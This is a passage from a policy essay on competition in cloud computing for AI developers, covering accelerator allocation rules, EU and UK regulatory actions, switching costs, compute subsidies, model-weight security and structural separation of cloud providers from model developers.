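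Each ground for refusing service should apply to the cloud provider's own AI division on the same terms. Security refusals are the easiest to abuse, because the evidence is often confidential. The provider could show the evidence to an independent arbitrator and give the customer a summary. The provider should be able to cut off an attack in progress at once and justify the decision afterwards.

### Sharing out scarce chips

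The sample bill prohibits a provider from favouring its affiliates when supply is short, but does not specify how to divide the available accelerators. The most obvious method is to divide them in proportion to what each customer requests. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 new accelerators. Its own AI division requests 80,000, and three rival developers request 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000. Each receives 62.5% of its request, so the division gets 50,000 and the rivals get 50,000 between them. But if the division doubles its request to 160,000, the rivals' total falls to about 33,000.

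Binding orders, which customers must pay for whether or not they use the machines, would discourage rivals from exaggerating their demand. They would have much less effect on the cloud provider's own division, whose payments stay within the company. An auction has a similar weakness. When the parent company wins, it gives up the payment it would have received from the highest outside bidder, but it may still bid more than the machines are worth to its division in order to keep them from rivals.

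A rule on how cloud providers ration scarce computing power should count the machines that a provider keeps for itself. American regulators applied a similar principle to railways, which rationed coal wagons among the mines when wagons ran short. The Illinois Central did not count the wagons that collected coal for its own locomotives, so mines that supplied the railway could receive more than their share. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered it to count them, and in 1910 the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad*.

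A practical rule for accelerators could cap the share of each new generation that goes to the provider's own division and to developers in which it has a stake. The remainder would go to other customers in proportion to their binding orders. Small customers could choose to have more accelerators for only part of the year. For example, a developer that wanted 10,000 accelerators but was allotted 6,250 for the year could instead have all 10,000 for seven and a half months. Any machines that outside customers did not take up within a fixed period would return to the provider.

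The ceiling on the division's share is the hardest number to choose. A ceiling that is too high has no effect, but one that is too low may lead the provider to build fewer data centres, worsening the shortage. An authority could start from the division's average share over the previous two years and lower the ceiling only if outside developers still faced longer waits.

Under the bill, federal agencies, state attorneys general and injured companies could all sue, and the companies could recover three times their losses. But a developer that waits nine months for accelerators may miss a whole generation of models, and damages several years later will not bring back its customers. An arbitrator who could order interim supply within weeks would be more useful. The provider would need to log every request, delivery and refusal, including those involving its own division, so that the arbitrator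 could check how it had treated each customer.

### The European cloud investigations

No jurisdiction has yet adopted an allocation rule of this kind for accelerators. The EU has come closest to regulating the large cloud providers as gatekeepers. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act. Two examined whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should become gatekeepers despite not meeting the Act's numerical thresholds. The third examines whether the Act can effectively deal with practices that make the cloud sector less competitive or fair (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

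On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it intended to designate them. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives reasons including high switching costs, investment that seems to have significantly outpaced competitors', and many years of market leadership. It also describes the companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud provider, and finds that both companies seem to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own ecosystems. The two investigations did not cover Google Cloud, although Google also sells accelerators to developers whose models compete with its own.

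By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not designated AWS or Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), missing the November date Stan had reported. On 4 December Hale (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, still described designation as a possibility. Two days later Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, reported that two unnamed sources expected it but that the Commission had not confirmed it. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. Amazon objects that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that further rules could deter investment in Europe.

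Designation of a cloud provider as a gatekeeper would probably change little for a developer waiting for accelerators. Stan summarises the DMA as stopping gatekeepers from favouring their own products, which is broadly right for search engines and marketplaces. But the relevant duty, in Article 6(5), concerns ranking, which the Act defines as the prominence of products in services such as search engines, marketplaces and virtual assistants. A queue for accelerators is not a ranking in this sense. Article 6(12) comes closer, requiring fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks.

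Other gatekeeper duties would help a little, though none of them determines who gets new chips. A gatekeeper may not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which would protect information about a rival's training runs. It also may not make contracts disproportionately hard to end, and it must let customers move their data, which complements limits on egress fees.

The third investigation could fill the gap. The Act sets a target of 18 months for such an inquiry, which would mean finishing in May 2027, and the June announcement included no results. If the Commission finds the current duties inadequate, it can extend a duty from some services on the Act's list to others, so it could apply Article 6(12) to cloud computing without new legislation. That would give developers a right to fair general terms. A cap on the provider's own use, or a detailed rule for allocating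 scarce chips, would go further and would probably require the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

### State-funded computing

Governments can also supply computing power themselves, which avoids the conflict of interest. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives researchers time on federal supercomputers, along with computing credits and other resources that companies contribute. The EU and its member states jointly fund supercomputers and have set up "AI factories" around them that offer start-ups and smaller firms computing time and advice. The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

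The table compares two of Europe's largest public machines with a commercial cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built in 2024. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), the size of a very large training run. The calculation assumes that each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Machine | Accelerators | Days for 10^26 operations |
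|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom (2025) | 5,448 | 531 |
| Jupiter, Germany, part-funded by the EU (2025) | About 24,000 | 121 |
| Colossus, xAI (at its 2024 launch) | 100,000 | 29 |

Commercial clusters have since grown much larger. Amazon announced in October 2025 that Project Rainier, a cluster it built for Anthropic, contained nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. Governments are planning clusters at the scale of the 2024 one. The EU's "AI gigafactories" would have about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the US Department of Energy announced a 100,000-chip machine called Solstice in October 2025. The UK government aims to expand its research computing twentyfold by 2030.

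Jupiter could in principle carry out a very large training run in four months, but it would have to turn away every other user, and public machines typically divide their time among hundreds of projects. They are also not meant to run a commercial chatbot for millions of people, so the base-case entrant would still have to rent accelerators to serve its customers. Public computing suits university researchers, safety testers and firms that adapt an existing model to a speciality. Those firms need far less computing power, and a grant of machine time can cover much of their fixed cost.

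A state could also buy capacity from commercial providers or require them to set some aside. One proposal that Ramzanali considers worth examining is a public cloud that the US government would create under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industrial production. Such a scheme could be much larger than a research programme, but during a shortage it would take accelerators away from private customers.

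### When computing subsidies help consumers

A government can subsidise firms' use of private computers instead of building its own. Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan a year on subsidies that cover up to 30% of the computing costs of firms working on large AI models. Shenzhen's programme is five times as large and covers up to 50%. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, use game theory to work out when such subsidies are worth the money and compare them with policies that encourage firms to compete on price.

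Their model has one provider of a general-purpose AI model and two rival firms, for example two makers of legal assistants, that adapt it with their own data. This fine-tuning takes place on the provider's machines. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning and another for using the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data, V, to use, and finally sets its own price to customers. More data means a better product:

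quality = quality of the original model + V

Fine-tuning costs the provider c_F × V², and cleaning the data costs the firm c_V × V². The costs rise faster than V because larger jobs use the machines less efficiently and larger datasets take disproportionately more checking. Demand for firm 1's product is:

demand = 1 − p₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + b(q₁ − q₂)

Here p is a firm's price and q its quality. The numbers a and b measure how strongly customers respond to differences in price and quality between the two firms. A policy that makes prices easier to compare raises a.

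Stronger price competition helps consumers only when the combined cost c_F + 2c_V is above a certain threshold. Subsidies always make consumers better off, but the benefit exceeds the public expense only when the combined cost is below another threshold. The following table shows the model's solutions for two sets of invented costs, with b and the quality of the original model set to zero. Consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond what they pay.

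| Result | Low costs (c_F = 0.23, c_V = 0.26) | High costs (c_F = 1, c_V = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price, without and with price competition (a = 0, a = 1) | 1.25, 1.02 | 0.83, 0.74 |
| Quality, without and with price competition | 1.00, 0.71 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Consumer surplus, without and with price competition | 0.56, 0.49 | 0.11, 0.17 |
| Consumers' gain from a 30% subsidy (a = 0) | 0.32 | 0.014 |
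| Public cost of that subsidy | 0.26 | 0.026 |

When costs are low, firms invest a great deal in quality. Price competition reduces the profit on each sale, so firms cut that investment, and consumers lose more from the worse product than they gain from the lower price. When costs are high, firms invest little in quality to begin with, so consumers gain more from the lower price than they lose in quality. Subsidies work better when costs are low, because a small cost reduction then leads firms to use much more data. When costs are high, firms barely respond, and the government pays nearly twice what consumers gain.

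Qian and colleagues conclude that as computing gets cheaper, subsidies may become worthwhile and policies to sharpen price competition may stop working. Beyond a certain rate, though, subsidies encourage more fine-tuning than is worthwhile for consumers. Encouraging firms to compete on quality, for instance by penalising false claims about AI products, helps consumers whatever the cost of computing, but reduces the firms' profits.

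The model has a single provider, so it cannot show whether subsidies help a new developer challenge the leaders. The subsidy lowers the provider's costs and can raise its profits. In the model, the provider also spends nothing on answering customers' questions, which is a major expense for a popular product. The cost thresholds come from the equations and are not estimated from real markets, so an official cannot tell whether a given industry is above or below them. The results are most relevant to application companies that build on somebody else's AI model. A government that wants more model developers would do better to subsidise accelerators from any provider, including smaller cloud companies.

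### What capability the access rule passes on

Equal access to accelerators does not transfer existing model weights, but it lets a recipient train a new frontier model, which someone could steal or the developer could publish. A duty to sell also limits providers' current discretion to turn customers away. Any order imposing this duty therefore has to include safeguards.

Identity checks on customers are the most basic safeguard. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, and that providers report certain large training runs. Ramzanali's bill would put the identity checks into force and delete the reporting, which some civil society groups had criticised as impractical and unrelated to proven risks. Keeping only the identity checks may be reasonable in a general cloud law, but it is a poor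 fit for an order that obliges providers to supply rival developers. The checks would not cover domestic customers or show what foreign customers are building.

Most existing rules identify powerful models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also used 10^26 for its main reporting duty. If accelerators run at 40% of peak speed and cost $4 an hour each, 10^25 operations cost about $28 million and 10^26 about $280 million.

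The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, now looks too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of the company's training runs had typically been too high. An order that required safety conditions only above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 they were, so it is unclear whether a threshold of 10^25 would have covered them all.

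Lowering the threshold helps for a while. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. Distillation weakens the measure further, because a distilled model can gain an ability without repeating many of the operations that produced it in the original model. Still, Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so control over large amounts of it remains a useful trigger for questions.

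A cloud provider knows how many accelerators a customer has connected and for how long, though it cannot easily count the operations they perform. An order could require a safety review whenever a customer reserves a connected cluster able to perform 10^25 operations within, say, three months. About 3,200 accelerators of the kind in the table could do that. The test should not use total accelerator-hours rented, because a chatbot with millions of users can consume as many as a training run without producing a new model.

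A public body should conduct the review, since a cloud provider with its own models has a reason to find fault with a competitor's. The developer would show how it protects its weights, agree to test the finished model for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks, and report the results before release. The provider's own division would go through the same process. Testing the finished model also catches cases that a threshold misses, such as a small training run that produces an unusually capable model.

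The hardest decision is whether to restrict publication of model weights. A public computing programme can make this restriction a condition of a grant and still fund the research. An authority has less room to impose it through a general access rule, because customers pay for the machines and the rule is meant to help rivals, including open-weight developers. A ban would be harder to defend than a narrow condition that let developers publish unless tests showed that the model had a dangerous ability not found in models already available for download.

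## Making it cheaper to change cloud provider

An access rule regulates how a cloud provider treats developers that cannot easily leave. If switching is cheaper, they can respond to bad treatment by moving, without waiting for an arbitrator.

Leaving a cloud provider is expensive because of egress fees (charges for moving data out), long spending commitments, software written for one type of accelerator, services that only one provider offers, and software licences that cost more on rival clouds. The fullest evidence on their combined effect is from the UK Competition and Markets Authority. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of customers change provider each year. In 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each supplied 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google supplied 5–10%. AWS and Microsoft had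 earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so prices 5% above the competitive level would cost them about £500 million a year.

The CMA found that many cloud customers think the costs of moving outweigh the benefits, so a low switching rate does not necessarily mean that they are satisfied. Its findings describe cloud customers in general. The small number who rent accelerators, mostly AI model developers, face partly different obstacles.

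### What it costs to move a petabyte

If a provider charges 5 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its systems, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out costs $50,000. The table compares the fee at that rate with the other costs of moving for three invented customers. The model developer is the base-case entrant with 15 million users, who each cost $140 a year to serve.

| Customer | Data to move | Yearly cloud bill | Egress fee | Fee as share of bill | Engineering cost of moving |
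|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 1 petabyte | $2.1 billion | $50,000 | 0.002% | $8 million |
| Maker of a legal assistant | 20 terabytes | $2 million | $1,000 | 0.05% | $200,000 |
| Film archive | 1 petabyte | $300,000 | $50,000 | 17% | $50,000 |

The developer's engineering cost is estimated by assuming that 40 engineers, at $400,000 a year each, need six months to adapt its software. Testing the new system by running a tenth of its service in both clouds for a month would cost another $17.5 million. Even if the egress price were ten times higher, the fee would be only a sixteenth of the engineering cost. For the film archive, which has simple files and little software to adapt, the fee doubles the cost of leaving. The CMA also observed that egress fees weigh most on smaller customers and on those that mainly store data.

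A company that keeps its data in one cloud and uses an AI service in another also pays the fee each time data crosses between them. For text, this costs almost nothing. A billion requests of 10 kilobytes each come to 10 terabytes, or $500. A company that sent 500 terabytes of video a month to a rival cloud's AI service would pay $300,000 a year. Egress fees therefore matter for competition in services that analyse video, medical scans or sensor data, but hardly at all for chatbots.

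### The end of switching charges in the EU

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts charges for leaving a cloud provider. Under Article 29, reproduced in Prighter's *Switching between data processing services*, a provider may currently recover only the costs directly linked to the switch, and from 12 January 2027 may charge nothing for the switching process. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, published draft guidance on these rules in October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* that the rules apply to every contract, including old ones.

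The ban will save the film archive $50,000, but other costs will remain. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists ordinary service fees, penalties for ending a fixed-term contract, storage at the new provider and the customer's own engineering. Providers may also still charge the actual cost of transfers when a customer uses two clouds in parallel, so the company that sends video to a rival's AI service will keep paying.

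A provider could exploit the distinction between switching and parallel use by treating a customer's gradual move as parallel use. It could also raise storage prices to recover the lost fee, or overstate what a transfer costs. An authority can reduce these risks by counting the move of a single service as a switch and publishing the method for calculating transfer costs.

A time limit can also make free transfer less useful, because a petabyte takes about 93 days to move at a gigabit per second. Until March 2026, Microsoft gave customers 60 days to transfer data for free and AWS gave them 90, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both then extended the period to 180 days for UK customers.

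The Data Act's coverage of large accelerator contracts is less clear. The Act regulates on-demand access to a shared, elastic pool of computing resources. According to Rijo, the ACM thinks a service must meet every element of this definition, although it would interpret doubtful elements broadly. Accelerators rented by the hour easily fit the definition. A cluster that a provider builds for one developer and leases to it for years may be neither shared nor on demand, so the largest developers' contracts could fall outside the rules. An authority writing its own switching rule should explicitly cover reserved accelerator clusters.

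The Act's text may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act* (2025) shows them line by line. The member states agreed their position on simplifying EU data rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act would add duties on switching.

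### Spending commitments and credits

Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. A developer might commit to spending $300 million over three years for 20% off, then want to leave after a year, having spent $100 million. If the contract makes it pay half of the remaining $200 million, a rival would have to do the remaining work for half the price to win the customer.

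The Data Act does not prevent this, because its preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, permits "proportionate early termination penalties". A provider that can no longer charge for egress could raise the penalty instead. A better rule would let the customer leave by repaying the discount it has already received. In the example, the customer would repay $25 million, because the first year's computing would have cost $125 million without the commitment. A rival would then need to be only 12.5% cheaper.

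Providers could evade this rule by inflating the list price to make the discount look larger. The authority should therefore measure the discount against what customers without commitments pay. A provider could also put office software and cloud computing under one commitment, so that a customer who switches cloud provider loses its discount on both. Requiring separate commitments for separate products would prevent that.

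The CMA decided against intervening here. It found that commitments were widespread but that rivals could profitably compete against them. It reached a similar view on free cloud credits, but warned that they could become harmful if their value grew or their scope changed. These conclusions are reasonable for the market as a whole but less convincing for a frontier developer, because few providers could take over such a large contract at any price.

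Cloud credits mostly affect start-ups. A young company builds on one provider's services while computing is free, and by the time the credits run out, its software depends on those services. Banning credits would remove support that many start-ups need. A milder rule could allow credits but forbid providers from requiring recipients to use the provider's own chips or models, or to repay the credits if they leave. The rule should also cover investments that a start-up must spend on the investor's cloud, since these have the same effect.

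### Software written for one type of accelerator

Nvidia's CUDA software ties a developer to Nvidia's chips, but the developer can still choose among the cloud providers that rent them. Software for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium usually ties the developer to the chip designer's own cloud.

A developer that changes chips has to rewrite the software that depends on them, check that the model still gives the same answers, and tune it until it runs fast enough. Poor tuning can cost far more than paying the engineers who do this work. If the base-case entrant's model did only 90% as much work per dollar on the new chips, the entrant's yearly bill of $2.1 billion would rise by $233 million. Its cost of serving a customer would rise from $140 to about $156, and its break-even market share from 15% to nearly 18%.

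One remedy would require a cloud provider that designs its own accelerators to publish full documentation for them and to give customers the same programming tools on the same day its own AI team gets them. Other companies could then write software that runs on several types of chip. The provider might release slower tools and keep the faster routines for itself, but an auditor could detect this by running the same model with both sets of tools and comparing the speeds.

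A stricter order could make the provider sell its accelerators to other clouds. This would further reduce customers' dependence on the provider's own cloud, but during a shortage it would leave fewer machines for its existing customers. The provider would also have less reason to invest in chips that its competitors could offer too.

The changes that AWS and Microsoft have made in the UK do not cover accelerator software. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to some degree. That would make it easier for a developer to rewrite its code, but the code could remain slower after the switch. An authority should find out how much slower before ordering a provider to publish its tools.

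### Managed services and software licences

A managed service is software that the provider runs for the customer, such as a database or a system for hosting models. Each provider's version has its own commands and features, so a customer that leaves can take its data but must rebuild whatever relied on the service. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical barriers were "the most important obstacle to switching or multi-cloud" (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). Switching also costs more when staff know only one cloud.

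The usual remedy combines common standards with complete documentation. Because of the Data Act, AWS now publishes a register of the formats in which customers can export data from more than 200 services. A provider can still comply with a standard for basic functions while keeping every attractive new feature outside it, or answer rivals' technical questions slowly. However, Kip Meek, who chaired the UK investigation, told the technology news site The Stack that prescribing how services must work together could hamper innovation. To reduce that risk, an authority could standardise mature functions such as storage and logins, and leave new services alone for their first few years.

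Licensing is a problem specific to Microsoft. The CMA found that AWS and Google can pay more for some Microsoft products at wholesale than some Azure customers pay at retail. Microsoft also withholds certain products from rival clouds, and in most cases customers cannot use their existing licences on those clouds. The affected products include Windows Server and the SQL Server database, which many businesses are unable or unwilling to replace.

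A remedy would require software licences to cost the same on every cloud and let customers move their licences between clouds. Microsoft could still favour Azure by charging $100 for a licence everywhere and taking $20 off the Azure computing bill. An authority therefore has to compare the whole bill, including computing discounts. This remedy would do little for a developer training a model, but it could affect where businesses buy AI services. In 2025 the CMA found that AI had a limited effect on customers' choice of cloud, but expected that effect to grow.

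### The UK's voluntary commitments

The 2025 investigation recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have strategic market status in cloud services, a status that would allow it to impose binding requirements on them. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes instead.

| Change for UK customers | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Free transfer period when switching | 180 days, up from 90 | 180 days, up from 60 |
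| Which moves qualify | Leaving one service is enough | Leaving one service is enough |
| Transfers for parallel use | At cost, as a contractual right | At cost, as a contractual right, including over its premium network |
| Direct links to rivals' data centres | Google first, then Microsoft, with some free capacity | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 |
| Rivals' requests for technical links | Through existing channels | Through a new process within six months |

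Meek called the decision sensible and pragmatic. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes, sets out the legal objection. Without a designation, rivals and customers have no formal right to take part, and no statute provides for monitoring or enforcing the promises. If the promises fail, the CMA must carry out an investigation, which can take nine months, before it can impose requirements. Customers can still sue a provider that breaks the new egress terms, because those terms are part of their contracts, but a rival cloud company that loses business has no such contract.

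Other critics doubt that the changes go far enough even if the companies keep their word. Kirkwood points out that several of the changes repeat duties that the EU's Data Act already imposed, and that the Act does not address the bundling of cloud services with other products. In the United States, *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) similarly argues that ending egress fees achieves little and that lawmakers should tackle bundles. The example above supports this view for model developers. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, predicts in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that arrangements outside the formal regime will have no real impact. Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon and would benefit from stricter rules.

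The CMA published its promised six-month review on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft had begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google, and had dropped transfer fees for departing customers. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another update in spring 2027, and *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a full investigation remains possible. In November the CMA began collecting evidence on login management and on Kubernetes, an open system for running applications on many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

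These results show that the companies delivered much of what they promised, but they do not yet show that customers benefit. The obvious measure is whether the share of customers who switch each year rises above 1%. Use of several clouds also matters, because a customer that can easily move part of its work can credibly threaten to leave even if it never does.

The CMA acted more firmly on licensing, where it saw no material progress. It opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026 and proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in October. The proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases, but not Azure itself. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports that more than a million UK businesses and public bodies use these products. How Microsoft licenses its software to rival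 clouds is among the first things the CMA wants to examine. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open and interoperable. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026), and any requirements on licence prices would come later.

### Keeping weights in more than one cloud

Switching rules don't give anyone new capabilities, because developers and businesses move only their own models and data. Ending egress fees does not make theft easier either. At 5 cents a gigabyte, transferring a one-terabyte model would cost $50, too little to deter a thief.

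Limits on the speed of outgoing traffic protect model weights, but a rule requiring providers to export customers' data quickly might lead them to remove those limits. The rule should therefore let each customer set its own limit and forbid the provider to raise it without the customer's consent. A developer could then move a petabyte of training data at full speed and send its weights separately, over a slow connection that its security staff monitor.

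During a switch, two providers hold the model weights for up to several months. The old provider then has to delete its copy, but the developer cannot fully verify that it has. If the developer encrypts the stored weights and keeps the only key, it can destroy the key when it leaves, making any leftover copy useless. This encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the machines need them in readable form.

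Keeping a model on several clouds adds more risk than switching once, because the extra copies of the weights remain. The developer chooses its hosts, so it can weigh that risk against a better price or protection from an outage. But the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen frontier model, and the developer may not take that fully into account. A safety review of the developer's security should cover each additional host before it receives the weights.

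If one login works on every cloud, a thief who steals an administrator's credentials may be able to reach the model weights on all of them. The CMA's request for easier login management makes sense for ordinary business software, but the rule should let frontier developers keep the systems that hold weights outside any shared login and require separate approval at each provider.

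## Separating cloud companies from model developers

Even with equal-treatment rules and cheaper switching, a cloud provider has the same reason to favour its own models and the developers it partly owns. Structural separation would remove that reason. No government has imposed it on the cloud business, so the evidence comes from other industries and from the contracts between cloud companies and developers.

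### The case for separation

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from models and applications, so that cloud providers would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity. They argue mainly that separation is easier to enforce than a non-discrimination rule. An authority can easily tell whether a company runs a forbidden business, but to enforce equal treatment it has to audit prices and practices, or wait for complaints from developers who may be afraid to report the supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect cloud companies that cannot own models to put more effort into improving their cloud services. They would let a company own both chips and a cloud, so Google could keep both its TPUs and Google Cloud.

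They do not think separation alone is enough. They would add a non-discrimination rule, because an independent cloud company could still turn developers away or charge them prohibitive prices.

In the 2026 essay *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology), Ramzanali writes that the most efficient approach is to make Amazon, Microsoft and Google divest their cloud businesses. The essay cites laws that kept railways out of coal mining, banks out of commerce, and telephone and energy companies out of neighbouring markets. Ramzanali adds that shareholders might gain, because some investors would pay more for a company that only sells cloud services. A gain for shareholders would not show that developers would gain too.

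The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, lists several forms of separation in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. One would bar cloud companies from the market for general-purpose AI models. Others would keep model developers out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in model developers. Neither Ramzanali nor AI Now estimates what separation would do to prices or to investment in data centres.

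### Five forms, from mild to severe

An authority can void contract terms that oblige a developer to use one cloud, to release its models there first, or to give the cloud company a board seat or confidential information. Both companies keep their businesses, and the cloud company keeps its investment in the developer. The authority also has to review spending commitments, because a cloud company could avoid the limits by requiring the developer to spend so much that it cannot afford a second provider.

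**A cap on shareholdings.** A rule might forbid a cloud company to own more than 10% of a developer. It would have to count non-voting shares, rights to profits and loans that convert into shares, because a cap on votes alone would miss most of the current stakes. The cap could be lower for an investor that is also the developer's main supplier. US banking law has a similar provision, a 2020 Federal Reserve rule which presumes that an investor with 15% to 25% of a company's votes controls it if business between the two reaches 2% of the company's revenue or expenses.

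**Separate accounts and management.** The cloud and model businesses stay in one group but keep their own books, managers and staff, and deal with each other by contract. In 1980 the US Federal Communications Commission ordered AT&T to sell data-processing services only through a separate subsidiary. It replaced the requirement with accounting and access rules in 1986, partly because duplicate operations were costly. In Britain, Openreach, which runs BT's local telephone and broadband lines, has been a legally separate company with its own board since 2018, though BT still owns it. Separate accounts also make a margin test possible. The same shareholders still profit when one division helps the other, so the order should tie managers' bonuses to their own division's results.

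**A ban on operating in both layers** would make a company choose between cloud and models. Narechania and Sitaraman cite as a precedent the Hepburn Act of 1906, which banned American railways from carrying goods in which they had a stake. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the ban so narrowly that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. Some railways then moved their coal into companies with largely the same shareholders, until the Court struck down one such arrangement in 1915. A cloud ban therefore has to cover shareholdings as well as direct operation.

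The ban must also define what developers may not do. If it barred them from owning computers, OpenAI and Anthropic could not build data centres. A better rule would bar developers from selling computing power to others. But Google could comply with that rule by closing its cloud business and keeping all its TPUs for Gemini, and its rivals would lose a supplier.

In a **forced sale**, the authority decides which business the company must sell, by when, and to whom. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which became independent in 1984 and at first could not offer long-distance service. Because the buyer takes over a working cloud business, a forced sale avoids the danger that the owner closes it. It is also the hardest form of separation to reverse. Ramzanali notes that AWS earns 66% of Amazon's profits, so the rest of Amazon would lose much of its investment money.

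A sale can also leave part of the conflict of interest in place. If AWS became independent and took Amazon's Anthropic shares with it, it would still have a reason to favour Anthropic, though that reason would largely disappear if Amazon kept the shares. However, in a spin-off the parent's shareholders receive the new company's shares, so at first the same people own both businesses. The order should forbid shared directors and executives until the two companies no longer have largely the same owners.

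### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has produced the best evidence on what a milder separation would have to undo. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to produce documents about three partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, blacking out many details to protect trade secrets.

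All three partnerships gave the cloud company a financial interest in the developer. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. The companies also shared revenue under their contracts, in some cases including revenue from the developer's own API.

In return, the developers promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff call circular spending. This arrangement lowers the investor's risk. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner failed. One provider told the press that a different team decided on the investment, but documents from several of the companies suggested that they saw investment and cloud spending as linked.

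Cloud companies' rights to influence developers varied. At least one cloud company could consult with its partner's leadership and received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one contract effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before it was available on the partner's cloud.

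The information rights matter most for competition between models. Cloud companies saw figures such as partners' revenue and customer numbers, and one described its partnership as a crystal ball for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, sometimes with a right to commercialise it. One company called its partnership a bridge until its own model was competitive. At least one planned to distil its partner's models by training its own on their outputs, which it could access under their contract.

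The developers also received a great deal, including technical support, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and computing discounts that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones.

The study also contains signs of harm to other developers. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs and hoarding them. Another document, from 2023, described a growing number of start-ups that the provider could not serve. Separation would not necessarily help those start-ups, since an independent cloud company would also prefer large customers. A rule on allocating scarce accelerators would help them more.

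The staff did not judge whether the partnerships were illegal or harmed competition overall, and the documents they reviewed end in September 2024. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair within days. The law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was uncertain. In the UK, the CMA had already opened and closed merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's ties with Anthropic.

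### The partnerships in 2026

The sums have grown greatly since the FTC study. The table's 2026 figures for Anthropic come from its share prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). For OpenAI, Quartz (2026) reports Microsoft's investment and stake, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports the planned cloud spending.

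| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested, FTC study | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Invested, 2026 | Over $13 billion | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
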